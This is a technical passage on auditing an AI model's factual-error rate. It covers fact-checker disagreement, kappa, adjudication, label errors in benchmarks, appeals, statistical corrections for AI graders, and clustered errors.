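Two careful fact-checkers can reach opposite verdicts on the same claim. The audit requires a single **reference label** for each claim, which is the verdict the auditors treat as correct, so the certifier has to choose how to settle disagreements.

### Why fact-checkers disagree

The claim or the evidence is often ambiguous. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document to check it against. At least 159 were ambiguous. In 38% of these, the document was incomplete or only hinted at the answer, and in 30% the wording had more than one reasonable meaning. Another 20% required outside knowledge, such as that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, and 10% depended on how much rounding to allow.

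Fact-checkers also have different thresholds for calling a statement false. In *TRILOGUE* (2026), a benchmark of spoken dialogue in three languages, two of the three English annotators agreed on 91.6% of the statements they judged, but the third called fewer of them false. Thresholds can vary a lot for words like "misleading" and "overstated". In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

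Fact-checkers may disagree because their instructions don't make clear what counts as false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes answers that are wrong from answers that merely go beyond the answer key. If the key says that a clear sky is "blue", a checker who accepts only what the key supports will reject "blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean". A falsehood audit should accept that answer, but it should reject "Paris, founded in 1887" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" because the date is wrong.

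Some verdicts depend on who is checking. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe reviews of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence that confirmed the answer, such as a decades-old paper. Verdicts also sometimes differ because a checker misreads a date.

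### How often they agree

People who check language models' answers typically agree on about nine in ten. Valjakka and colleagues had two annotators judge the same 300 short answers, and the annotators gave the same verdict on 271 (90.3%). Agreement was lowest, at 86%, on questions about popular misconceptions. In the study of AI search answers, two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. The researchers considered this high enough to have only one person label each remaining claim.

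Agreement is much lower on difficult cases. Seo and colleagues reexamined 344 statements for which an AI fact-checker had made a well-argued case against the benchmark's label. Pairs of annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of them.

In an audit, agreement will look better than this, because most of the assistant's claims are plainly true. But if two people each marked 1% of claims false at random, they would still agree on about 98% of them. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement by chance:

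κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two checkers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each checker uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the 300 short answers. For *FACT-AUDIT* (2025), three professional fact-checkers reviewed 600 machine-made test items, and their average kappa was 0.76 on the reference answers and 0.66 on the evaluations of model output.

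Suppose two checkers judge 1,000 of the hypothetical assistant's claims:

| | Checker B: true | Checker B: false |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A: true | 975 | 10 |
| Checker A: false | 10 | 5 |

If two fact-checkers agree on 98% of claims and each calls 1.5% of them false, the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.985² + 0.015² = 0.9705, and kappa is only 0.32. If each called half of the claims false, with the same 98% agreement, kappa would be 0.96. Real data show the same effect. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms and proverbs, two annotators agreed on 94.0% of one model's outputs with a kappa of 0.58, and on 91.5% of another's with a kappa of 0.84.

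*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because, it says, kappa understates agreement when one label dominates. But the low kappa in the example also reflects a real problem, since the checkers agreed on only five of the 25 claims that at least one of them called false. The assistant's falsehood rate is 0.5% if the certifier counts only the claims that both checkers call false, 1.5% if it relies on either checker alone, and 2.5% if one "false" verdict is enough. The certifier should publish all four counts, because neither the 98% raw agreement nor the kappa of 0.32 shows this range.

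### Combining the verdicts

The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote, which *CAAFC* (2026) uses to turn three annotators' verdicts into one reference label. If each of three checkers is wrong about 5% of claims, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about only 0.7%. That is still too high for a 1% limit, because nearly all of those mistakes would fall on true claims, and an assistant with an actual falsehood rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate of 1.2%.

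In **adjudication**, a senior checker looks at the evidence for each verdict and decides. This allows a lone checker who has found the decisive source to prevail, when a majority vote would overrule them, and it stops one mistaken dissenter from getting a correct answer marked false. When the exam's organizers had several experts review a set of questions on biology, chemistry and health, the experts disputed about 18% of the answers. If one dissenter had been enough to count an answer as disputed, the figure would have been 25%.

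A **latent-class model** estimates the truth and the checkers' accuracy together. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979. Let π be the share of claims that are false, sⱼ the chance that checker *j* marks a false claim false, and fⱼ the chance that checker *j* marks a true claim false. If checker 1 marks a claim false and checkers 2 and 3 mark it true, then

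chance that the claim is false = π·s₁(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) / [π·s₁(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) + (1 − π)·f₁(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)]

Nobody knows these rates at the start, so a computer estimates them from the majority verdicts. It then uses the estimated rates to recalculate the chance that each claim is false, uses those chances to re-estimate the rates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Suppose 1% of claims are false and each of three checkers wrongly flags 0.2% of true claims, but checker 1 catches 90% of false claims and the other two each catch 50%. If only checker 1 flags a claim, the majority verdict is "true", but the estimated chance that the claim is false is 53%.

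When errors are rare, even a large sample can contain too few false claims to estimate what share of them each checker catches. For example, a sample of 1,941 claims from an assistant with a falsehood rate of 0.5% contains only about ten false ones.

The model also assumes that, for a given claim, one checker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Checkers who use the same wrong source break this assumption. Suppose two of them look up the Orrin Island lighthouse on a travel website that repeats the wrong date, 1871, while their colleague finds 1817 in the lighthouse authority's history. The majority accepts the false claim. If this keeps happening, the model will overestimate how often the colleague rejects true claims and give the colleague's correct verdicts too little weight.

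Shared evidence can also make a grader look better than it is. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, human annotators agreed more with one automatic checker than with another, but they had relied mainly on the first checker's search results. Pooling opinions doesn't always help either. In *FUSE* (2026), a simple combination of AI verifiers chose one of 50 answers to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It chose correctly 51.4% of the time, slightly less often than random choice (52.1%).

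The hypothetical certifier uses adjudication, and runs a latent-class model only to find checkers whose verdicts need a closer look.

### Wrong labels in well-known tests

Even expert-written answer keys contain many errors. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of its public answers. The research group FutureHouse had earlier estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely had answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. The way questions were selected may have contributed to these errors. The organizers kept mainly questions on which leading models' answers didn't match the key, so a question with a mistaken key could be kept because the models answered it correctly.

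Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 HLE questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 (some only in the explanation) and classified 689 as uncertain. For each revision, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and other experts made the final decision. Models' accuracy rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points where the question or answer had changed. On those items, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Some of the gain may be circular, because the reviewers consulted models' answers when looking for errors. The models' ranking hardly changed, but that wouldn't reassure a certifier, who compares one assistant with a fixed limit.

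Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up SimpleQA. After removing near-duplicates and rebalancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, corrected other answers, and allowed a range for numerical ones, such as the longitude of Lilongwe. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 out of 100. The team then removed questions that every leading model could answer, which lowered the score to 55.6, almost the same as the model's 55.1 on the original test. Comparing only the two published versions would therefore hide the effect of the bad labels.

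Label errors can also change how fact-checking models rank. Seo and colleagues found that 117 of their 1,749 statements (6.7%) had the wrong label. After they corrected these labels and removed the ambiguous statements, MiniCheck, a small specialized model, fell from second place to fifth.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program to compare models' answers to trivia questions with lists of accepted names. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written which answer, reviewed 500 high-confidence answers that the program had marked wrong. They confirmed 493 (98.6%) as real errors, with a kappa of 0.94. The other seven were borderline cases or technical failures, such as an answer that gave Winston Churchill's birthplace as Woodstock instead of Blenheim Palace, which is in Woodstock. The annotators could see the official answer, so they may have overlooked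 mistakes in the key. They also reviewed only answers marked wrong, so the check can't show how many errors the program missed.

The 98.6% comes from a test in which about a fifth of the models' confident answers were wrong, and it wouldn't hold in an audit where errors are rare. If all seven doubtful cases were correct, the program wrongly flagged about 1 correct answer in 300. At that rate, it would raise about two false alarms for every three real errors when checking an assistant with a true falsehood rate of 0.5%.

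### Checking every claim twice

In the hypothetical audit, two fact-checkers judge each claim independently, without seeing each other's verdicts, the developer's name or the number of errors found so far. The annotators for *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) compared models under neutral labels that changed from item to item, so they couldn't learn to recognize a model by its label. The certifier can also mix in answers from other assistants to keep the fact-checkers from recognizing the audited model.

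The checkers record their sources and, where possible, start with different ones. If they disagree on 2% of the 1,941 claims, a senior checker settles about 39. The senior checker sees the evidence for both verdicts but not which checker gave each one, and also reviews verdicts the checkers agreed on when those rest on a single shared source.

The senior checker can return "unresolved" if equally good sources conflict, or if the claim has two reasonable readings with different verdicts. The certifier should write down when to use this verdict, because people seem to avoid it. When English and Kazakh annotators for *TRILOGUE* disagreed with a label of "not enough information", they usually chose a definite verdict instead. Researchers sometimes leave undecided items out of their statistics, as in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), which excluded 25 "unable to decide"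 annotations when measuring agreement. The certifier keeps them and calculates the upper bound both ways:

| False claims | Unresolved claims | Upper bound if unresolved claims are true | Upper bound if they are false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0.74% | 0.94% | Pass |
| 8 | 7 | 0.74% | 1.19% | Fail, but only because of unresolved claims |
| 14 | 2 | 1.13% | 1.25% | Fail |

The assistant has to pass with every unresolved claim counted as false, as with claims for which nobody can find evidence. In the second row, the certifier could ask more specialists to review the seven unresolved claims, provided the plan allowed for this in advance.

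### Politically contested claims

Official records normally settle who won an election or what last month's published unemployment rate was. Checkers should follow reliable records even if one political party rejects them, because treating every disputed claim as unresolved would let anyone make a fact uncheckable by disputing it.

Sometimes the evidence itself is divided, as it is on minimum wages and employment. An answer that reports the disagreement is correct. An answer that flatly asserts either side's conclusion should get the verdict "unresolved", and an answer that claims all the studies agree is false.

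Other disputes are about definitions. "Crime has risen" may be true of offenses recorded by the police but false of those that people report in surveys. If the assistant names a measure, the checker uses it. If it doesn't, and the usual measures give different results, the claim is unresolved. Whether a tax is fair is a matter of opinion, so the checker assesses only the figures that the assistant cites about it.

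To limit partisan bias, the certifier can recruit checkers with different political views and agree with them on rules for choosing sources before the audit. It can also plant pairs of mirrored claims, such as equally exaggerated statistics in favor of each party, and see whether checkers treat them alike. If checkers rate the assistant's claims false more often when they favor one party, that alone doesn't prove the checkers are biased, because the assistant may make more false claims in that party's favor.

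### Appeals

The developer may have evidence that the checkers missed, so it should be able to appeal. But it has no reason to contest a false claim that the checkers accepted. Suppose 15 of the 1,941 claims are false. The checkers miss four of them and wrongly mark five true claims false, so they count 16 errors and the assistant fails. If the developer contests only the "false" verdicts and gets the five mistaken ones overturned, the count falls to 11. The plan allows 12, so the assistant passes with 15 false claims in the sample.

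The certifier should therefore review verdicts in both directions. New reviewers reexamine three groups of claims without knowing the original verdicts or which claims the developer contested:

- the contested claims
- every claim on which the first two checkers disagreed
- a random 300 of the claims that both checkers called true

If the 300 include one missed error, there are probably about five more among the remaining 1,600 or so, and the certifier has to recheck all 1,600 before changing the result. Every audit should include this review, because a review done only after a fail would never catch an assistant that passed because of missed errors. An appeal also shows the developer the test questions, so the certifier can't use them again.

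## Using AI graders without inheriting their errors

An AI grader can check far more claims than people can, but it makes mistakes too. When the assistant's errors are rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

### Two kinds of grader error

A grader's **true-positive rate** is the share of false claims that it flags, and its **false-positive rate** is the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. (Several of the papers below reverse these labels and treat a correct answer as the positive case.) Suppose a grader has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and checks 10,000 claims from an assistant with a falsehood rate of 0.5%:

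| | Claims | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| False | 50 | 45 |
| True | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

More than four-fifths of the flags are false alarms. The error rate based on the grader's flags is 2.44%, almost five times the true rate, so the assistant appears to be far over the 1% limit.

High agreement with humans doesn't rule this out. This grader judges 98% of the claims correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would judge 99.5% correctly.

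The 75% agreement with humans that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 grader is harder to interpret. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did, and took this as a reason to trust it. That may be right, since people miss errors too, but the system card gives neither a true-positive nor a false-positive rate. The comparison also probably included many more doubtful claims than ordinary traffic does. The grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as incorrect. If humans marked no more than that, the two could have disagreed on at most 9% of a random sample, far less than the 25% implied by OpenAI's figure.

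Saeed and Razniewski compared their AI grader with a human expert on 99 encyclopedia claims, 33 each that the grader had marked "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". The expert saw the same evidence and called only 24 claims refuted, so at least nine of the grader's 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong by the expert's standard. A common disagreement was whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. For an audit, results broken down by verdict are more useful than overall agreement because they show how far to trust a "refuted" verdict.

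### Correcting the flagged share

If the certifier knows both of the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the share of claims flagged. Let θ be the true falsehood rate, *q* the flagged share, and TPR and FPR the grader's two rates. Flags come from false claims that the grader catches and true claims that it wrongly flags, so

q = TPR · θ + FPR · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the **Rogan–Gladen correction**, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

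θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (2.44% − 2%) / 0.88 is 0.5%, the correct rate. In practice, the certifier has to estimate TPR and FPR from a **calibration sample** of claims that both humans and the grader have judged.

**Prediction-powered inference** uses the calibration sample to measure the grader's average error directly. If *Q* is the flagged share in the large sample, and *H* and *G* are the shares of the calibration sample that humans call false and that the grader flags, then

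estimate = Q + (H − G)

Suppose humans call 10 of 2,000 calibration claims false and the grader flags 49. The grader's rate is 1.95 percentage points too high, so the certifier subtracts that from 2.44% and gets 0.49%. A tuned version controls how much the grader counts:

estimate = H + λ · (Q − G)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The best value in between depends on how well the grader's verdicts correlate with the human ones.

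The two methods assume different things about the calibration sample. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) favour Rogan–Gladen because it works even if the calibration sample and the audit have different shares of false claims, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs the grader's average error to be the same, which normally means drawing the calibration sample at random from the audited claims. If half of the calibration claims were false, the grader would flag 46% of them, and plain prediction-powered inference would add four points to the 2.44% instead of subtracting almost two.

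When the calibration sample is random, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved this for large samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They also compared the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots, using a tenth of the data for calibration. The average 90% interval for a chatbot's win rate was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with tuned prediction-powered inference. But their simulations only covered rates of 10% or more, far above the rates in this audit.

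*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) showed that Lee and colleagues' assumption can fail badly. In its test, Mistral Large graded biology answers from two models. The grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as TPR − FPR, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With one calibration sample shared between the models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate placed Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with calibration data from each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

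Much smaller shifts matter when the limit is 1%. Suppose the certifier measured the grader's false-positive rate as 2% on an older version of the assistant, but the rate is 1.6% on the new version because it writes more clearly. If 1% of the new version's claims are false, the grader flags 2.48% of them, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0.55%. The certifier therefore has to calibrate on the audited assistant's own claims, drawn from the same mix of subjects. Doing so removes Rogan–Gladen's main advantage over prediction-powered inference.

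### The "Noisy but Valid" test

A certificate needs a pass mark as well as a corrected estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build one from the Rogan–Gladen relation. Their null hypothesis is that the assistant's error rate is at or above the threshold *t*. At exactly that rate, the grader would flag a share

t′ = TPR · t + FPR · (1 − t)

The assistant passes if the flagged share is far enough below t′ that chance is an unlikely explanation. With *N* grader labels, and n₁ false and n₀ true claims in the calibration sample, the cut-off at 95% confidence is

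t′ − 1.645 · √[ t′(1 − t′)/N + t² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − t)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

The first term under the root is the sampling error in the flagged share. The others reflect uncertainty about the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates.

Take the 1% limit and the same grader. The certifier has 50,000 grader labels and 2,020 human labels, 20 of them "false", which is about what a random sample from an assistant at the limit would contain. The shifted threshold t′ is 2.88%, and the cut-off is 2.34%. After correction, a flagged share of 2.34% corresponds to a falsehood rate of 0.39%:

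| Test | Highest measured falsehood rate that passes |
|---|---|
| Grader, with error rates estimated from the 2,020 human labels | 0.39% |
| 2,020 human labels alone, with perfect labels assumed | 0.59% |
| Grader, with error rates known exactly | 0.86% |

The grader makes the test harder to pass. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 38% of the time, compared with 78% if people simply checked 2,020 of its claims and allowed 12 errors. (A calibration sample with 20 false claims would itself fail that simpler test, so the table compares pass marks and doesn't describe an assistant that would pass.)

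Feng and colleagues call the distance between the first and third rows the "oracle gap". It arises because the grader's error rates have to be estimated. Here, 91% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate. The calibration sample contains about 40 false positives, and by chance it could easily have contained 34 or 46. Even an unlimited number of grader labels would raise the pass mark only to 0.41%.

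Feng and colleagues tested classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and the safety of answers from the small model Alpaca-7B. The rate of wrongful passes stayed near the intended 5%. Their test did better than human labels alone when the grader was good, but prediction-powered inference usually did better than both. None of the experiments involved factual claims, and the main simulation used a threshold of 25%, at which failures are common.

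The paper's theorem gives weaker control of wrongful passes than the finite-sample guarantee the paper describes. It limits the risk to 5% plus a remainder of unspecified size, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size, including the number of false claims in the calibration sample. With 20 false claims, that remainder could be large. The cut-off uses 1.645, a quantile of the normal curve, and the normal approximation is poor when events are rare.

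In the worked case, the approximation happens to be conservative, and an assistant with a falsehood rate of exactly 1% passes between 3% and 4% of the time. But if the grader never flagged a true claim and still caught 90% of false ones, it would have a 12% chance of catching all 20 false claims in the calibration sample. The formula would then treat its true-positive rate as known to be 100%. The overall risk of a wrongful pass would be about 11%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds in future versions.

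The 5% is also an average over possible calibration samples. In about one in 50, a grader with a true false-positive rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 2.7% or more. An assistant with a falsehood rate of exactly 1% would then pass at least 84% of the time. A certifier who reuses that calibration sample repeats the error in every audit. Feng and colleagues also recommend using separate data to choose the grader. If the certifier tries several graders and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration sample, its measured error rates will probably be too low.

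### Why so many grader labels add so little

The variance of each estimate, for an assistant at the 1% limit with the same 2,020 human labels and 50,000 grader labels, shows how little the grader contributes:

| Estimate | Variance, compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.8 times |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.2 times |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.74 times |

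Only the tuned version improves on the human labels, by 26%, and it does so by giving the grader a weight of just 0.3. With a very large grader sample, the proportion of variance it saves is the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones:

θ(1 − θ) · (TPR − FPR)² / [q(1 − q)]

This correlation is low because most flags are false alarms. For an assistant with a falsehood rate of 0.5%, the saving drops to 16%.

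Lee and colleagues' formula gives the accuracy a grader needs for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone. If the assistant's falsehood rate is 0.5% and the grader is wrong equally often about true and false claims, the grader must be wrong less than 0.49% of the time to help. It therefore has to be at least as reliable as the assistant. Grading may be easier than answering, especially with web access, but the certifier can't assume that it is.

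Graders often fail to reduce the number of human labels needed on much harder material, where errors are common. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, needed fewer human labels than direct checking, and none did on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. The comparison also favored graders, because it assumed unlimited grader labels and ignored the effort of finding enough wrong answers for calibration.

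In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) get more accurate estimates from a small calibration sample by restricting the grader's error rates to a plausible range. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence. However, a wrong range can bias the estimates. A developer tracking progress can reasonably accept that risk, but it undermines a certificate's guarantee of a 5% limit on wrongful passes.

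### Checking every flagged claim

A random calibration sample uses human effort inefficiently. In the worked case, people check 2,020 claims, but the grader has flagged only about 58 of them, and almost all of the rest are true.

In **two-phase checking**, the grader reads a large random sample of claims, then humans check every claim it flags and a random sample of the rest. The flags no longer count as errors themselves, so a false alarm costs some human time but doesn't distort the result. If *F* of the *N* claims are flagged and confirmed false, *U* are unflagged, and humans find *x* false claims among *m* of the unflagged ones, then

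estimated rate = F/N + (U/N) · (x/m)

This is inverse-probability weighting, with an inclusion probability of 1 for flagged claims and m/U for the others. Chen and colleagues give a general formula for labelling probabilities that depend on the grader's verdict, but leave developing it to future work.

Suppose the grader reads 20,000 claims from an assistant with a falsehood rate of 0.5%:

| Grader's verdict | Claims | Actually false | Checked by humans |
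|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 488 | 90 | 488 |
| Not flagged | 19,512 | 10 | 1,572 |

With 2,060 human checks, the estimate has a standard error of 0.073 percentage points, compared with 0.155 if people had checked 2,060 claims at random, a 78% reduction in variance.

To turn this into a valid test, the certifier can split the 1% allowance in advance, as with risky and ordinary traffic, into 0.6 percentage points for falsehoods the grader flags and 0.4 for those it misses. The assistant passes if humans confirm no more than 101 flagged falsehoods in the 20,000 claims and find no more than 2 falsehoods in the 1,572 unflagged claims. This keeps the risk of wrongly passing an assistant at or below 5%.

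The assistant in the table would pass about 84% of the time, compared with 76% for a purely human test with 2,060 claims. The gain is much smaller than the drop in variance suggests because the certifier can't assume that the grader misses few falsehoods, and must use most of the human checks to prove it. But the result is valid however bad the grader is. A grader that missed half of the falsehoods would make the assistant more likely to fail.

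*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which of a grader's preferences humans would probably share and refers only the uncertain ones to humans for review. This can improve the labels, but it doesn't bound the error rate unless humans also check a random sample of the verdicts that the system trusts.

Researchers already use the same weighting in other fields. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) oversampled risky passages among 46,479 machine translations from Pali. A panel of language models checked 3,000 passages and found major errors in 6.9%. Weighting to correct for the oversampling reduced the estimate for the whole collection to 2.9%, but it did not correct any mistakes the panel made.

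Two-phase checking still leaves humans too much to read under the severe standard. If half of the allowance of 1 in 10,000 is reserved for severe falsehoods that the grader misses, humans have to read 59,914 unflagged answers and find no severe falsehoods. Humans can read less if the grader is first tested on planted falsehoods, such as real answers with a dangerous dose substituted for the correct one. If the grader catches all 29 planted falsehoods, we can be 95% confident that it catches more than 90% of such falsehoods. The assistant can then pass if the grader checks 33,285 answers and humans confirm no severe falsehoods among those it flags. This assumes that the grader catches the assistant's own mistakes at least as often as planted ones.

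### Favouritism and shared mistakes

That assumption may well be wrong. A grader could favour answers that resemble its own, a bias called **self-preference**. Choi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both list it among the known biases of AI graders. It can't explain GPT-5's lead over o3 in OpenAI's claim-by-claim test, though, because o3 was the grader and self-preference should have helped o3.

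To detect favouritism, the certifier needs a second grader from another developer. In Fiedler's biology test, Google's Gemma 4 31B was much worse at judging answers from Gemma 3 than from Qwen, by 0.35 on the same 0-to-1 measure. Mistral Large, which has no family tie to either model, showed a gap of 0.29, so the cause may be that Gemma 3's biology answers were harder to judge, rather than favouritism.

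A grader from another developer can still share the assistant's mistakes, because both may have learned the same misconception or found the same unreliable web page. Suppose the grader catches 90% of the falsehoods in a calibration sample from other models, but only half of the audited assistant's falsehoods. If the assistant's true falsehood rate is 1.5%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 0.82%.

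Adding more graders may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 confident errors by one AI judge with the verdicts of three language models on the same items. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. One explanation is that the written criteria clearly supported one answer but the human label gave another. If so, some of the human labels may have been wrong. Asking one grader repeatedly is also not a substitute for independent checks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models repeated verdicts on the same item as correlated, so ten identical verdicts count for less than ten independent ones.

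The random sample of unflagged claims is the main protection against both problems, provided that the checkers don't see the grader's verdict and don't start from the sources the assistant cited. The certifier should also report the grader's misses separately for each subject where severe falsehoods are likely, because a grader that is reliable on sports results may be poor at spotting a wrong dose.

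## Correlated errors, random outputs and changing configurations

The sample sizes so far assume independent errors. In practice, false claims come in groups, so an audit that checks whole answers needs to include more claims than the earlier plans specify.

### Why false claims come in groups

Claims in one answer often depend on the same source or the same guess. If the assistant confuses Orrin Island with another island, its figures for the population, the lighthouse and the tides may all be wrong. A mistake early in a conversation also tends to carry over into later answers to the same user. An outdated web page can cause errors in the answers to everyone who asks about its topic.

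To see how much this matters, score each claim 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. If *p* is the falsehood rate, one score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two claims in the same answer. The number of false claims in an answer with *m* claims then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the claims were independent, only the first term, mσ², would remain. The second term adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of claims. The factor in square brackets is the **design effect**, which is how many times larger the sample must be to make up for the clustering.

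With 8 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. The 1,941-claim plan rounds up to 243 whole answers, or 1,944 claims. Multiplying by 2.4 raises this to about 4,670 claims from about 583 answers, with up to 28 false claims allowed. A certifier who ignored the clustering and checked only 243 answers, allowing 12 errors, would pass an assistant with a falsehood rate of exactly 1% about 15% of the time, instead of 5%.

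The 0.2 is an assumption. At falsehood rates near 1%, it means that if one claim in an answer is false, each of the others has about a 20% chance of being false too. The formula also assumes that all answers have the same number of claims. If half of them have 2 claims and half have 14, the average is still 8, but a claim is, on average, in an answer with 12.5 claims, and the design effect is 3.3.

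Checking every claim in an answer is therefore an inefficient way to measure the claim-level rate. Suppose that obtaining an answer and splitting it into claims costs as much as checking one claim:

| Claims checked per answer | Design effect | Answers needed | Claims checked | Total cost, in claim checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,941 | 1,941 | 3,882 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1,165 | 2,330 | 3,495 |
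| 4 | 1.6 | 777 | 3,108 | 3,885 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 583 | 4,664 | 5,247 |

Checking two claims per answer is cheapest, but the hypothetical certifier checks every claim because it also publishes the response-level rate and looks for falsehoods that an answer only implies. The severe standard counts answers, so clustering of errors within an answer doesn't affect it.

Clustering matters only if the certifier samples by user or topic. If it draws answers one at a time from the whole log, the draws are independent even though answers to the same user resemble each other. If it instead draws 60 users and takes 10 answers from each, and the correlation between answers to the same user is 0.05, those 600 answers give about as much precision as 414 independent ones.

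Verdicts can also cluster by fact-checker, since a strict checker will be strict about every claim. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar effect with AI judges. On a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Adding judges reduces this kind of error, but adding test items doesn't. The certifier should therefore assign the claims at random to many checkers.

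### Measuring the clustering

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual correction, **clustered standard errors**, from the social sciences to language models. If answer *i* has Mᵢ claims, of which Fᵢ are false, and p̂ is the overall share of false claims, then

clustered standard error = √[Σ (Fᵢ − p̂Mᵢ)²] / ΣMᵢ, summing over the answers

Each term compares the number of false claims in an answer with the number expected at the average rate. Squaring gives extra weight to answers with several errors. Suppose 583 answers, with eight claims each, contain 20 false claims in total. The falsehood rate is the same however these are distributed, but the standard error is 0.09 percentage points if they are in 20 different answers and 0.19 points if they are in five answers with four each.

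Miller calculated how much larger this standard error was than the ordinary one on three tests. In two of them, groups of questions share a passage, and in the third, MGSM, each mathematics problem appears in ten languages. The last two columns follow from Miller's ratios if all groups in a test are the same size.

| Test | Questions per group | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Implied correlation |
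|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| DROP | 16.4 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |

These are correlations between questions, not between claims in one answer, so they show only that 0.2 isn't an outlandish guess. The certifier should estimate the correlation from a pilot sample. The software package in *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation for language-model tests with decades-old methods.

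Auditors can also resample whole answers, which keeps each answer's claims together. A computer draws 583 answers from the sample with replacement and recalculates the falsehood rate. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of these rates serves as an upper bound.

Both methods fail when few answers contain errors. If none do, both give an upper bound of zero. If two of 583 answers contain four false claims each, resampling gives an upper bound of about 0.43%. But the true share of answers with errors could be as high as 1.1%. The falsehood rate would then be about 0.54% if each of those answers had four false claims, and higher if some had more.

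The betting score from sequential testing avoids this problem. The certifier treats each answer as one draw and sets *t* to the share of its claims that are false. The score is valid however strongly the claims in an answer depend on each other, so the certifier doesn't have to estimate the correlation. If answers differ in length, the certifier must draw each one with probability proportional to its number of claims. This method needs a larger sample. With λ = 1 and the clustering assumed here, an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% needs about 780 answers on average to pass.

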